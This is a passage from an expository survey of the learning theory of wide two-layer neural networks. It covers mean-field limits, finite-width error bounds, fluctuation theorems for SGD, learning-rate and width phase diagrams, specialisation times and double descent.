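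- Disturbing one neuron must have little effect on the others. Averaged over neurons, this sensitivity can be at most of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the time needed to learn the teacher.

Under these conditions, the distance between the network's distribution of neurons and the limit's is at most a polynomial in $d$ and $t$, divided by the square root of the smaller of $K$ and the number of training examples.

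Glasgow and colleagues applied the theorem to targets that depend on a single direction of the input. How hard such a target is to learn depends on its information exponent $k^{\ast}$, the degree of the lowest non-constant term in its Hermite expansion. For $k^{\ast}\ge4$, learning takes a time of order $d^{k^{\ast}/2}$. With $d=100$ and $k^{\ast}=4$, that is about 10,000, and a Grönwall factor with $L=1$ would be $e^{20{,}000}$. They proved that a number of neurons polynomial in $d$ is still enough to keep the network close to the infinite-width limit.

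A one-dimensional sketch shows how the exponential can disappear. Suppose a neuron's overlap $\alpha$ with the target direction grows at a speed $\alpha^{k^{\ast}-1}$. Two neurons that start slightly apart pass through the same values of $\alpha$, one a fixed time after the other. The distance between them is the speed times this delay, so it grows by the same factor as the speed, however long the growth takes. As $\alpha$ rises from about $1/\sqrt d$ to order one, the speed grows by a factor of $d^{(k^{\ast}-1)/2}$, or 1,000 in the example above. The proof uses a related property that the paper calls self-concordance, which bounds the local curvature at a neuron in terms of its speed.

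### A bound for all times

The 2026 theorem of Glasgow and Bruna drops the conditions on the shape of the potential and asks instead that the limit's test error fall fast enough. It starts from an equation for the displacement $\Delta_k$ between neuron $k$ and its reference neuron:

$$\frac{d\Delta_k}{dt}=A_k\Delta_k-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}H_{kj}\Delta_j+s_k+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The matrix $A_k$ is minus the curvature of the potential at the reference neuron, so it increases the displacement wherever the potential curves downwards. Differentiating the potential twice and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

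$$|A_k|=\big|\big\langle(f_\infty-f^{\ast})\,\nabla^2\varphi\big\rangle\big|\le C\sqrt{E(\rho_t)} .$$

The amplification therefore fades as the limit's error $E(\rho_t)$ falls. Over all of training, it multiplies a displacement by at most $\exp\big(C\int\sqrt{E(\rho_t)}\,dt\big)$. If the error falls as $(1+t)^{-c}$, the integral equals $2/(c-2)$ for $c>2$ and is infinite for $c\le 2$. For example, it is 2 for $c=3$ and 10 for $c=2.2$.

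The damping term contains $H_{kj}=\langle\nabla\varphi(x;\theta_k)\,\nabla\varphi(x;\theta_j)^{\top}\rangle$, evaluated at the reference neurons. When the displacements of many neurons together change the output, the change counts as an error, and gradient descent reduces it. This damping does not act on displacements whose effects on the output cancel.

The source $s_k$ is the sampling error in the force on each neuron, about $1/\sqrt K$. It remains after the limit has converged, so the displacements can keep growing, at worst like $t/\sqrt K$. The output deviates less from the limit. In a direction that the second term damps at rate $\lambda$, the source is at most about $\sqrt{\lambda/K}$, because it acts through the same gradients as the damping. The displacement then levels off at no more than about $1/\sqrt{\lambda K}$, and it changes the output by only $\sqrt\lambda$ times as much,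 or at most about $1/\sqrt K$. For $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and $K=10{,}000$, the weights can move by 1 while the output moves by 0.01. A wide network can therefore compute nearly the same function as the limit even after its neurons have moved far from their partners.

The smaller terms, which are quadratic in the displacements, limit this argument to times up to roughly $K^{1/6}$. By then the limit's error has fallen to about $K^{-c/6}$. Gradient descent never raises the error after that, so both networks stay close to the target and therefore to each other. The resulting bound on the squared gap between their outputs, valid at all times, is of order

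$$K^{-\min(1,\,c/6)},$$

up to logarithms and factors that depend on $d$. An error that falls as $t^{-6}$ or faster gives the full sampling rate of $1/K$, whereas $c=3$ gives only $1/\sqrt K$. The factors also grow exponentially with the length of any initial plateau, so a plateau of length $\log d$ costs a power of $d$.

The theorem covers gradient descent on the exact test error or on a fixed set of examples, with smooth activation functions and equal output weights. Glasgow and Bruna expect it to extend to trained output weights but have not checked every detail. The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU neurons whose weights can get arbitrarily close to zero, so one can't simply combine it with the convergence rates that Chizat and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, even though those rates are fast enough for sufficiently smooth targets.

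Glasgow and Bruna checked the decay condition on ReLU networks anyway, using 32,768 neurons to approximate the infinite-width limit and targets of four degrees of smoothness. In 128 dimensions, the integral of $\sqrt E$ levelled off for all four targets. In two dimensions, it kept growing for the roughest target, for which the local theory predicts an error of order $t^{-2}$, exactly at the boundary of the condition. They acknowledge that errors on many real tasks fall more slowly than $t^{-2}$. Nobody knows yet whether finite networks stray from the limit in such cases or whether the proof is too weak to show that they stay close.

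### The distribution of the gap

Central limit theorems give the gap's actual size rather than an upper bound, at least for very wide networks and a fixed training time. They describe the rescaled difference $\sqrt K(\hat\rho_t-\rho_t)$, where $\hat\rho_t$ is the empirical distribution of the $K$ trained neurons. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved the first such theorem for SGD. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2024), in *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem*, replaced several arguments they considered incomplete and extended the theorem to mini-batches and weak noise on the weights. In the limit, the rescaled difference follows a linear equation driven by Gaussian noise.

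The weak noise has a standard deviation of $K^{-\beta}$ per step, and training takes about $K$ steps per unit of time, so the noise spreads the neurons' distribution by about $K^{1-2\beta}$. This vanishes if $\beta>1/2$. The central limit theorem requires $\beta>3/4$, since otherwise this spreading is at least as large as the random fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt K$. At $\beta=3/4$, the paper gives an example in which the variance of the network's predictions grows without bound during training.

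According to Glasgow and Bruna, a 2020 theorem by Chen, Rotskoff, Bruna and Vanden-Eijnden shows that, at late times, the time average of $K$ times the squared output gap stays bounded if the error on a fixed training set falls as $t^{-4}$. The theorem takes the width to infinity first and then the time, so it doesn't give the width needed at a given time.

The 2024 theorem specifies the fluctuations only through the equation they solve. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, solved it and also closed a gap in the earlier proof. For a step size of $\alpha/K$ and batches of $B$ examples, the variance of the output at input $x$ after $Kt$ steps is approximately

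$$\mathrm{Var}\,f_K(x)\approx\frac1K\Big[\mathrm{Var}\,F_0(\theta)+\frac{\alpha^2}{B}\int_0^t\mathrm{Var}\,q_s\,ds\Big].$$

Here $F_0(\theta)$ measures how a neuron that starts at $\theta$ affects the final prediction at $x$, both directly and through its effect on the other neurons. It comes from solving an equation backwards from time $t$. The quantity $q_s$ is the effect that a random training example seen at time $s$ has on the same prediction. Before training, $F_0(\theta)$ is just $\varphi(x;\theta)$ and the formula reduces to the sampling error.

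Only the first term comes directly from the number of neurons. The second is proportional to $1/K$ because the step size is proportional to $1/K$. Over about $K$ steps, random effects of order $1/K$ each add up to a variance of order $1/K$. This term would vanish faster if the step size shrank faster with width, and larger batches reduce it at any width. As with the effective step size, someone comparing widths can mistake the benefit of smaller steps for a benefit of more neurons.

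To estimate how uncertain a prediction is, practitioners often train several networks from different starting weights and measure how much they disagree. In principle, they could use the formula to compute the part of this disagreement that comes from finite width, without training all the networks. The paper demonstrates this on a regression problem with one input, using a single very wide network in place of the infinite-width limit.

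Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, extended the theorem to smooth nonlinear functions of the neurons' distribution, among them the loss. Applied to the test error, their result gives

$$E(\hat\rho_t)\approx E(\rho_t)+\frac{2}{\sqrt K}\big\langle(f_\infty-f^{\ast})\,\xi\big\rangle,$$

where $\xi(x)$ is the Gaussian fluctuation of the output, with mean zero. If the limit still has some error, the test errors of very wide networks therefore scatter symmetrically around the limit's, with a spread of order $1/\sqrt K$. About half of the networks do better than the infinitely wide one. This also explains why the bound from 2019 on the difference in test error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt K$. If the limit has learned the target perfectly, the term vanishes and a difference of order $1/K$ remains, which can't be negative.

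### When the step size does not shrink

All these theorems let the step size go to zero, either separately or as the width grows. De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues, in *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, studied what happens at other rates. They gave each neuron a step proportional to $K^{\beta-1}$, where $\beta$ now controls the step size. For $\beta<1$ the steps shrink with width, and each neuron's path becomes deterministic once its starting weights are known. In their continuous-time model, with a constant $\beta$ and batches of $B$ examples, the expected squared distance from this path is at most of order

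$$\frac{K^{-(1-\beta)}}{B}+\frac1K .$$

The first term can shrink very slowly. For $\beta=0.75$ and single examples it is 0.1 at $K=10{,}000$.

At $\beta=1$, the step size stays the same and the neurons' paths remain random at any width. Each neuron in the model follows the average gradient plus random motion whose strength depends on the data. In the special case where this motion is equally strong everywhere and in all directions, it is equivalent to adding an entropy term that favours spread-out neurons to the training objective.

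Each neuron in the model has its own independent noise, so the distribution of neurons becomes deterministic at infinite width, although individual paths stay random. In real SGD, the noise is correlated across neurons, as with the copies of a teacher neuron, and averaging over them can't remove the shared part. De Bortoli and colleagues left the proof for actual SGD steps to future work, and that proof would have to deal with this correlation.

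One of their own experiments illustrates the problem. They gave a million neurons identical starting weights and trained the network on MNIST seven times. The weight they tracked ended at the same value in every run with $\beta=0.75$, but at different values with $\beta=1$. Neurons that start identical stay identical, so with $\beta=1$ the whole network differed between runs, not just the paths of single neurons.

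They compared accuracy only on CIFAR-10, using ReLU networks, batches of 100 and weights averaged over the later part of training.

| Width | Test accuracy, shrinking steps ($\beta=0.75$) | Test accuracy, constant steps ($\beta=1$) | Training accuracy, shrinking / constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 100% / 97.2% |
| 10,000 | 56.0% | 56.5% | 100% / 97.2% |
| 50,000 | 56.7% | 57.7% | 100% / 99% |

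Constant steps gave up to one percentage point higher test accuracy than shrinking steps, which De Bortoli and colleagues attribute to the noise acting as a regulariser. This is plausible, since the networks with shrinking steps fitted every training image. But the table omits the spread between runs, so a difference this small is weak evidence.

Accuracy also rose by 1.2 points in both columns as the width grew tenfold. With constant steps, a smaller step size can't explain the gain. But this is a classification task with reused images, and the theory above doesn't establish whether the gain comes from smaller random fluctuations or from a change in what the average network learns.

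### Does a shrinking gap lower the test error?

It is tempting to argue that the random part of the output shrinks as $1/K$ and that the test error must therefore fall with width. The expected test error has another part that depends on width. Let $b_K(x)$ be the difference between the average output of many networks of width $K$, trained from different random starts on different data, and the output of the limit. Expanding the square gives

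$$\overline E_K=E_\infty+\big\langle\mathrm{Var}\,f_K\big\rangle+2\big\langle(f_\infty-f^{\ast})\,b_K\big\rangle+\big\langle b_K^2\big\rangle .$$

The variance term is positive and of order $1/K$. The shift $b_K$ is zero before training, because a random sample has the right mean on average. The trained network depends nonlinearly on the sampled weights, so positive and negative deviations no longer cancel exactly. The remainder is proportional to their variance, so $b_K$ is typically of order $1/K$ too. Its square is negligible, but its product with the limit's remaining error is of the same order as the variance term and can have either sign.

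The central limit theorems show that the shift is small compared with $1/\sqrt K$, but they don't determine its sign or its size at order $1/K$.

A network small enough to solve by hand shows both signs. Take a single input $x$ with $\langle x^2\rangle=1$, the target $f^{\ast}(x)=x$, and linear neurons whose output weights start equal to their incoming weights $w_k$. Gradient descent keeps the two equal, so the output is $ax$ with $a=\frac1K\sum_kw_k^2$, and the test error is $(a-1)^2$. In the mean-field scaling,

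$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a(1-a),\qquad a_t=\frac{a_0\,e^{2t}}{1+a_0(e^{2t}-1)} .$$

If the $w_k$ start as Gaussian numbers with variance $\bar a$, the limit starts exactly at $a_0=\bar a$, while a finite network starts at a random value with that mean and variance $2\bar a^2/K$. The formula for $a_t$ is a concave function of $a_0$, so randomness in the start lowers the average of $a_t$. This hurts if the limit's output is still too small and helps if it is too large. Expanding to second order gives these values at $t=0.5$:

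| Starting value $\bar a$ | Error of the limit | Variance term | Shift term | Expected error at $K=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0723 | $+0.31/K$ | $+0.20/K$ | 0.0774 |
| 3 | 0.1056 | $+0.09/K$ | $-0.23/K$ | 0.1042 |

In the first row, wider networks do better on average. In the second, the error rises with width, even though the output's variance falls as $1/K$ in both rows. With enough training, both the limit and the finite networks reach zero error.

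We can therefore safely infer test error from the fluctuations when the infinite-width limit learns the target completely, because the shift is multiplied by the limit's remaining error, which is then zero. The inference can fail when training stops early, when the limit is stuck on a plateau, or when it converges to a function other than the target. In those cases, we have to measure the shift.

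Ensembles can separate the variance from the shift, because averaging the outputs of $J$ independently trained networks of width $K$ divides the variance term by $J$ and leaves the shift unchanged. The difference in error between a large ensemble and a single, much wider network therefore measures the effect of the shift. If the errors match, the wider network's advantage came almost entirely from lower variance. In the second row of the table, a large ensemble of 100-neuron networks would have an error of about 0.103, lower than that of an infinitely wide network. The networks in the ensemble have to train on different examples and start from different weights, because averaging doesn't remove noise they share.

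The expansion in $1/K$ assumes that every network stays near the limit, so it doesn't apply to the narrow students in Bach and Chizat's experiments, some of which got stuck while others learned the teacher. A stuck network is a large deviation from the limit, and the narrow students' average error depends mainly on how often they get stuck. Near $K=M$, that frequency can affect it far more than either term of order $1/K$.

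## When width, input dimension and learning rate grow together

The overlap equations and the distributional dynamics describe the same algorithm but seem to predict different final errors. With a few neurons and a learning rate $\eta$ held constant as the input dimension $d$ grows, the overlap equations predict that label noise leaves an error that further training can't remove. With very many neurons and a step size that shrinks to zero at fixed $d$, the distributional dynamics predicts that the effect of the noise disappears and the student can learn its teacher perfectly. Because the two theories differ in step size as well as width, the extra neurons may not be the only reason for the different results.

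Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, let all three quantities vary together. Their student has output weights fixed at $1/K$. It learns from a teacher with output weights $1/M$, one fresh Gaussian example at a time. Dividing the output by $K$ puts a factor $\eta/K$ into every first-layer step, so a single step changes the overlaps by two terms of size

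$$\underbrace{\frac{\eta}{Kd}}_{\text{learning}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\eta^2}{K^2d}}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The learning and noise terms correspond to the $\eta$ and $\eta^2$ terms of the overlap equations, and label noise enters only through the $\eta^2$ term. The noise term is smaller than the learning term by a factor of $\eta/K$, which is the student's effective step size.

### The phase diagram

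Suppose the width grows as $d^{\kappa}$ and the learning rate scales as $d^{-\delta}$, so a positive $\delta$ means smaller steps in higher dimensions. The noise term is then weaker than the learning term by a factor of $d^{\kappa+\delta}$, so only the sum of the exponents affects their balance. At $d=10{,}000$, making the student 100 times wider or the learning rate 100 times smaller gives $\kappa+\delta=1/2$. Either change weakens the noise a hundredfold and raises the number of examples needed from about $d$ to about $d^{3/2}$, or a million.

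Veiga and colleagues divide the possible values of $\kappa+\delta$ into four regions:

| $\kappa+\delta$ | Stronger term | Examples needed to change the overlaps | Result for large $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 (perfect learning) | Learning | $d^{1+\kappa+\delta}$ | The error due to label noise vanishes |
| Exactly 0 (plateau) | Neither | $d$ | An error proportional to the noise variance remains |
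| Between $-1/2$ and 0 (bad learning) | Noise | $d^{1+2(\kappa+\delta)}$ | The student learns nothing about its teacher |
| Below $-1/2$ | Noise | No known scale | The proof gives no deterministic equations |

In the bad-learning region, the weights move, but their overlaps with the teacher stay at their starting values. At $\kappa+\delta=-1/4$ and $d=10{,}000$, noise substantially changes the student's weights within about 100 examples, which is too few to find the teacher's directions in 10,000 dimensions. Below $-1/2$, the formula for the number of examples gives less than one. A single step can then change the overlaps by a large amount, so the random differences between examples don't average out.

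The classical overlap equations, with constant $K$ and $\eta$, correspond to the point $\kappa=\delta=0$ on the plateau line. The mean-field limit lies in the perfect-learning region, but not because of width alone. In the notation of Mei and colleagues, $\eta/K=d\varepsilon$ at every width, and this vanishes only because they also take $\varepsilon$ to zero at fixed $d$. Their later requirement that $\varepsilon$ be small compared with one over the number of weights per neuron is equivalent to the condition for perfect learning. So the two theories agree wherever both apply, but rest on different assumptions about $d\varepsilon$.

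The diagram depends on dividing the network's output by $K$. In a committee network, the effective step size is $\eta K$, so widening has the opposite effect. Dividing the output by $\sqrt K$ gives an effective step size of $\eta$, regardless of width.

For a fixed amount of data, the perfect-learning region offers less than its name suggests. When every student neuron copies a teacher neuron, the earlier formula for the final error gives

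$$\tfrac12E\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi}\cdot\frac{\eta}{K},$$

while the number of examples needed to get there grows as $Kd/\eta$. The product of the two does not contain $\eta/K$. With $n$ examples, a student whose $\eta/K$ suits that budget can therefore reach an error of order $\sigma^2d/n$, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the teacher, whether it gets its small steps from width or from the learning rate. Veiga and colleagues accordingly advise staying in the perfect-learning region but close to the plateau line, where training needs fewer examples.

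### What the theorem and the simulations support

The theorem behind the diagram extends the one that Goldt and colleagues proved for fixed width, and fills some gaps in their proof. Let $\delta t$ be the larger of the learning and noise terms, and measure time as the number of steps times $\delta t$. Up to time $\tau$, the expected deviation of any overlap from the differential equations is then at most

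$$e^{C\tau}\,\log(K)\,\sqrt{\delta t}.$$

The error bound here grows only logarithmically with width. The factor $e^{C\tau}$ is a more serious limitation, as in the finite-width bounds. If a student with random starting weights takes time of order $\log d$ to leave the first plateau, this factor can outweigh $\sqrt{\delta t}$. If the starting overlaps are exactly zero, the solution of the equations never leaves the plateau. In the perfect-learning regime, label noise is therefore no longer an obstacle, but a bad start can still prevent the student from learning.

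Veiga and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their simulations by choosing starting weights whose overlaps did not depend on $d$. They trained error-function students with $K=8$ neurons on a teacher with $M=4$ neurons, so two student neurons can share each teacher neuron exactly. They held the width fixed, let the learning rate fall as $d^{-\delta}$, and plotted the final error against $d$ on logarithmic axes. The theory predicts straight lines with slope $-\delta$.

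| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Fitted slope for $\delta=1/2$ | Fitted slope for $\delta=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $-0.458$ | $-0.201$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | $-0.494$ | $-0.295$ |
| $10^{-2}$ | $-0.497$ | $-0.201$ |

The fits for $\delta=1/2$ are close to the prediction, especially at the two higher noise levels. Those for $\delta=1/4$ differ from it by about a fifth, some above and some below, so they support the trend more than the exact exponent. In a comparison at $d=1000$, smaller learning rates led to lower final errors and slower training. Going from $\delta=0$ to $\delta=1/2$ should change both the final error and the training speed by a factor of about 32.

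All of these runs changed the learning rate. There is less evidence for growing width, because the number of overlap equations increases as $K^2$ and Veiga and colleagues did not solve them for wide students. Instead, they ran SGD at $d=100$ with several combinations of $\kappa$ and $\delta$. In the perfect-learning region, errors fell towards zero even with a learning rate that grows with $d$, provided the width grew faster. But runs in the bad-learning region ended with errors similar to those at $\kappa=\delta=0$, rather than failing as the theory predicts for large $d$. At $d=100$ and $\kappa+\delta=-1/4$, the noise term is only about three times as strong as the learning term, so the regions are not clearly separated at this size.

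### One set of equations for three limits

Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, noticed that the theorem does not need a large input dimension. It needs only a small value of $\eta/(Kd)$, together with a bounded $\eta/K$. If one measures time as the number of steps times $\eta/(Kd)$, a single system covers every case:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=F_R(Q,R),\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=F_Q(Q,R)+\frac{\eta}{K}\,N(Q,R).$$

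$F_R$ and $F_Q$ describe gradient descent on the test error, and $N$ contains the noise from single examples. Increasing $d$ makes $\eta/(Kd)$ small but does not change $\eta/K$, so the run becomes predictable but the noise term remains. A large $K$ at constant $\eta$, or a small $\eta$ at constant $K$, makes both ratios small, so the run becomes predictable and the noise term disappears.

Without the noise term, the equations no longer contain $d$. Two students with the same starting overlaps should therefore follow the same learning curve even if their input dimensions differ. Simulations with $K=10$ and $M=5$ at several small dimensions confirmed this. The dimension still affects learning through the starting overlaps, since random weights overlap less with the teacher when $d$ is large.

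The equations are hard to use for wide students because $Q$ alone has $K^2$ entries. Arnaboldi and colleagues therefore split each neuron's weights into a part in the span of the teacher's neurons and an orthogonal remainder. They keep each neuron's $M$ overlaps with the teacher and the length of its remainder, and treat the remainders as pointing in independent random directions. For $K=1000$ and $M=2$, this replaces about a million numbers with 3,000. As $K$ grows, the neurons form a distribution over $M+1$ variables instead of $d$, which makes the mean-field equation much easier to solve.

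The approximation changes the test error by at most order $1/\sqrt K$, plus $1/\sqrt d$ if one also ignores the small random overlaps between remainders. Both bounds grow exponentially with training time, like the older finite-width bounds at fixed $d$. The proof requires starting weights with no preferred direction. Arnaboldi and colleagues note that the real remainders need not be independent, because their overlaps affect each neuron only through an average over all $K$ neurons, where they mostly cancel. This cancellation requires the largest eigenvalue of the remainders' overlap matrix to stay small compared with $K$, which they argue informally but do not prove.

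### When the teacher is as wide as the input

So far the teacher has had a fixed number of neurons. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt let the width of both networks grow in proportion to $d$. Student and teacher have equal width, $K=M$, and the labels contain no noise. Each network's output is the sum of its neurons divided by $\sqrt K$, with no trained output weights. The learning rate tends to zero, which puts the student in the perfect-learning region of the phase diagram.

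The overlap matrices now grow without limit, so Zhou and colleagues follow averages such as

$$\frac1K\sum_{i,m}R_{im}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1K\sum_{i,m}R_{im}^2,$$

together with the same two averages for $Q$. To see what these averages measure, one can expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which splits the teacher's output into a linear part, a quadratic part and parts of higher degree. The student learns the linear part after about $d/\eta$ examples, and the averages of first powers describe this stage. It learns the quadratic part after about $d^2/\eta$ examples, and the averages of squares describe that. For odd activation functions such as tanh, there is no quadratic part and the second stage is missing.

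During both stages, the individual overlaps between student and teacher neurons look like draws from a Gaussian distribution of width about $1/\sqrt d$. Zhou and colleagues assume that they are Gaussian, which lets them write equations for the four averages alone. The test errors predicted by these equations closely match simulations at $K=400$ and $d=100$ until the error stops falling. At this point the student has learned the best quadratic approximation to its teacher, which a kernel method could also learn from about $d^2$ examples. Each student neuron is a mixture of teacher neurons and resembles no particular one, whereas on the plateau of a small committee network the student neurons are nearly identical to one another.

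Specialisation breaks the Gaussian pattern because some overlaps become large while most stay small. The four averages then no longer determine how training continues. Zhou and colleagues found five quantities that describe the whole run when the student starts partly aligned with its teacher, but they don't capture the transition from a random start.

They could still estimate when the transition comes. Let $r$ be the smallest degree above 2 whose coefficient in the Hermite expansion is not zero. It is 3 for tanh and for ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU), and 4 for ReLU. Degrees 1 and 2 don't count, because the student has already learned them collectively and they no longer pull its neurons apart. The largest overlap $\omega$ between a given student neuron and any teacher neuron then grows on average by

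$$\text{(constant)}\cdot\frac{\eta}{Kd}\,\omega^{r-1}$$

per step. Its starting value is the largest of $K$ Gaussian numbers, about $\sqrt{\log K/K}$. Adding up the growth until $\omega$ reaches order one gives a specialisation time of

$$\frac{K^{1+r/2}}{\eta\,(\log K)^{(r-2)/2}}$$

steps, up to a constant. The learning rate can't be arbitrarily large, because the noise of single examples shrinks $\omega$ by an amount proportional to $\eta^2\omega/(Kd)$. This shrinkage stays below the initial growth only if $\eta$ is at most of order $(\log K/K)^{(r-2)/2}$. With the largest admissible rate, specialisation takes about

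$$\frac{K^{r}}{(\log K)^{r-2}}$$

steps. Doubling both $K$ and $d$ from 100 to 200 should therefore multiply the number of examples by about 7 for tanh and 12 for ReLU, though it multiplies the number of weights by only 4. A single student neuron learning from a single teacher neuron with no terms below degree $r$ needs about $d^{r-1}$ examples, apart from logarithms. The extra factor of $K$ arises because each student neuron has to find one teacher neuron in an output to which $K$ of them contribute.

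In simulations with a fixed learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, specially designed activation functions with $r$ from 3 to 6, and networks of up to $K=d=560$, the measured times followed the formula closely. They did not show the slowdown from noise that the $K^r$ law includes. Zhou and colleagues explain this with an effect they call quadratic shielding. Random steps that disturb the linear or quadratic part of the output create an error that training soon corrects, so part of the noise never accumulates. To check this, they trained 16 students from the same starting weights on different examples and found that the overlaps spread apart more slowly over long times than over short ones. For ReLU, shielding could shorten the optimised specialisation time by a factor of about 75, but the derivation leaves the power of $K$ unchanged.

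A ReLU student can also get stuck at a positive error. Beyond degree 1, its expansion contains only even terms, so a neuron can specialise just as easily in the direction opposite to a teacher neuron, and with fixed output weights the student cannot undo this. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Safran and Shamir in which a few surplus neurons overcame this kind of problem, but their own experiments always give student and teacher the same width, and they leave unequal widths to future work. The $K^r$ law describes how training time grows with the size of the whole problem, and does not cover widening the student alone.

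### Structure in directions that carry no signal

In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) studied a student whose width is proportional to $d$, learning from a very small teacher whose noise-free output depends on only a few directions of the input. The student's output is an average over its neurons, and SGD trains both layers on a number of examples proportional to $d$. The ratio $\eta/K$ stays constant, which places the student on the plateau line.

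Nearly all of the student's first-layer weights lie in directions that don't affect the label. SGD adds structure as well as noise in these directions. Each example moves every neuron along the same input vector, by an amount that depends on the shared error $\Delta$. Some of these updates follow a consistent pattern across neurons, and as they accumulate, the neurons' orthogonal remainders become correlated.

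The correlation appears in the eigenvalues of the remainders' overlap matrix. With $K=d=1000$ and random starting weights, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and about 4. Demir and Doğan trained a ReLU student on 2,000 examples from a tanh teacher with $\eta/K=0.8$. A few eigenvalues, which they call spikes, separated from the rest, and the largest reached $63.3\pm1.6$ over five runs, or about 0.063 per neuron. That is only 5.5 percent of the remainders' mean squared length, but $40\pm3$ percent of the mean squared length of the parts aligned with the teacher. When they halved the width and input dimension together, the largest eigenvalue roughly halved (a ratio of $0.52\pm0.02$), so the amount per neuron does not shrink in larger networks.

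A linear example shows why a spike can matter more than the far larger bulk. Suppose the output weights have a mean square of 1. For inputs that agree in the teacher's directions, the output should be constant, but the remainders make it vary. An eigenvalue $\ell$ contributes at most $\ell/K$ to this variance. Starting weights therefore contribute at most 0.004 at $K=1000$, because independent remainders average out across neurons. The largest spike can contribute up to 0.063, because many neurons share its part of the output and averaging does not remove it. Demir and Doğan derive a corresponding term for nonlinear students, using an approximate model of the trained network. The term is positive unless the output weights cancel the shared part, which makes it zero. It measures variation between inputs for one trained network, whereas the $1/K$ fluctuations of mean-field theory are differences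 between training runs.

To test whether training the direction of each neuron's remainder does harm, one experiment fixed these directions at their initial values in a student with $K=d=300$. SGD still trained the remainder's length, the part of the neuron aligned with the teacher and the output weight. After 6,000 examples with $\eta/K=1$, this student had a lower test error than one trained by ordinary SGD. The parts aligned with the teacher grew at a similar rate in both students, so faster learning of the signal does not explain the lower error.

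But besides removing the spikes, freezing largely prevented the remainders from growing longer, which they did under ordinary SGD. Demir and Doğan acknowledge that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the spikes. The theory also assumes smooth, bounded activation functions, while this experiment used ReLU. Freezing in this form isn't practical either, because it requires knowing the teacher's direction. Still, it does show that the task needs only a small part of the first layer, since a further reduced student with 301 trained parameters instead of 90,300 had practically the same test error as the frozen one.

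This drawback comes from training many weights at a constant effective step size, not from width in general. If we ignore the pull that shrinks the spike again, its size per neuron grows roughly as $(\eta/K)^2\,n/d$. Over the $Kd/\eta$ examples that learning takes, this comes to about $\eta/K$. A student that widens at constant $\eta$ should therefore lose its spikes along with the rest of the noise.

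### What the fixed-dimension limit cannot show

The mean-field limit at fixed $d$ sends $d\varepsilon$ to zero, which removes the lasting error of the plateau line, the bad-learning region and spikes. Symmetry also rules out spikes in this limit. With Gaussian inputs, all directions orthogonal to the teacher are equivalent, so none can stand out if the initial distribution of neurons is symmetric across them. In a real run, the particular examples SGD samples break this symmetry and make one direction stand out. The constant-step model of De Bortoli and colleagues cannot produce spikes either, because its noise is independent across neurons.

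The mean-field limit cannot capture the $K^r$ specialisation time because it sends the width to infinity while keeping the teacher and input dimension fixed. With a fixed $d$ and enough random neurons, some already point almost exactly at each teacher neuron before training starts. But in 100 dimensions, fewer than one random neuron in a million has a cosine above 0.5 with a given direction, so a student with a few hundred neurons almost certainly has none. The limit can still describe a slow escape from small overlaps if $d$ is large, as Glasgow and colleagues showed for a single relevant direction. However, it does not cover a teacher whose number of neurons grows with the student's width.

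## When training examples are reused: width and overfitting

SGD usually goes through the same training set many times, but the one-pass theory applies only to the first visit to each example. By the second visit, SGD has already adjusted the weights to fit that example's label, including its noise.

In a linear network, one step with effective step size $\eta S$ changes the output on the example itself by about $-\eta S\Delta$, and the change on a new input is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. With $d=784$ and $\eta S=0.1$, a step removes 10 percent of the error on its own example but shifts the output on another input by only about 0.4 percent of that error. Over hundreds of visits to the same examples, these changes can add up until the network reproduces the noisy labels. The training error, measured against those labels, then falls below the noise level, while the test error stops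 falling or rises.

Reusing examples also changes the random motion of SGD. Each example moves the weights in proportion to its current error, so the weights stop moving once the network fits every example exactly, even at a constant learning rate. This removes the lasting error proportional to $\eta\sigma^2$ that one-pass SGD leaves, but the network has memorised the label noise.

There is much less theory for SGD that reuses training examples than for one-pass SGD. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* that one-pass theory cannot capture overfitting, and that earlier high-dimensional theories of repeated passes applied only to linear models or to batches that grow with the training set. Their equations cover two-layer networks of fixed width and small batches, but describe a continuous-time approximation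 that does not match SGD exactly in high dimension. Most of what we know about width and reused data therefore comes from gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), simulations and error bounds.

### Double descent

Consider a single linear neuron that gradient descent trains to the end on $n$ Gaussian examples. If $n>d+1$, its average test error is

$$E=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

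This is about $\sigma^2/3$ for $n=4d$ and about $10\sigma^2$ for $n=1.1d$. Near $n=d$, only one weight vector fits all the labels, and reproducing their noise can require very large weights. If $n<d$, many weight vectors fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest. The noise then contributes only $\sigma^2n/(d-n-1)$, which shrinks again as $d$ grows.

As a model grows while its training set stays the same, its test error can fall, peak where the model is barely large enough to fit every training label, and then fall again. Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent in 2019. Early stopping and weight decay both lower the peak.

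In a two-layer network, how test error changes with width depends on which layer is trained. Ba and colleagues (2020) analysed the limit in which the number of training examples $n$, the input dimension $d$ and the width $K$ grow in proportion. When gradient descent trained only the output weights, the test error peaked near $K=n$ and then fell with width. When it trained only the first layer, the test error did not depend on how over-parameterised the network was.

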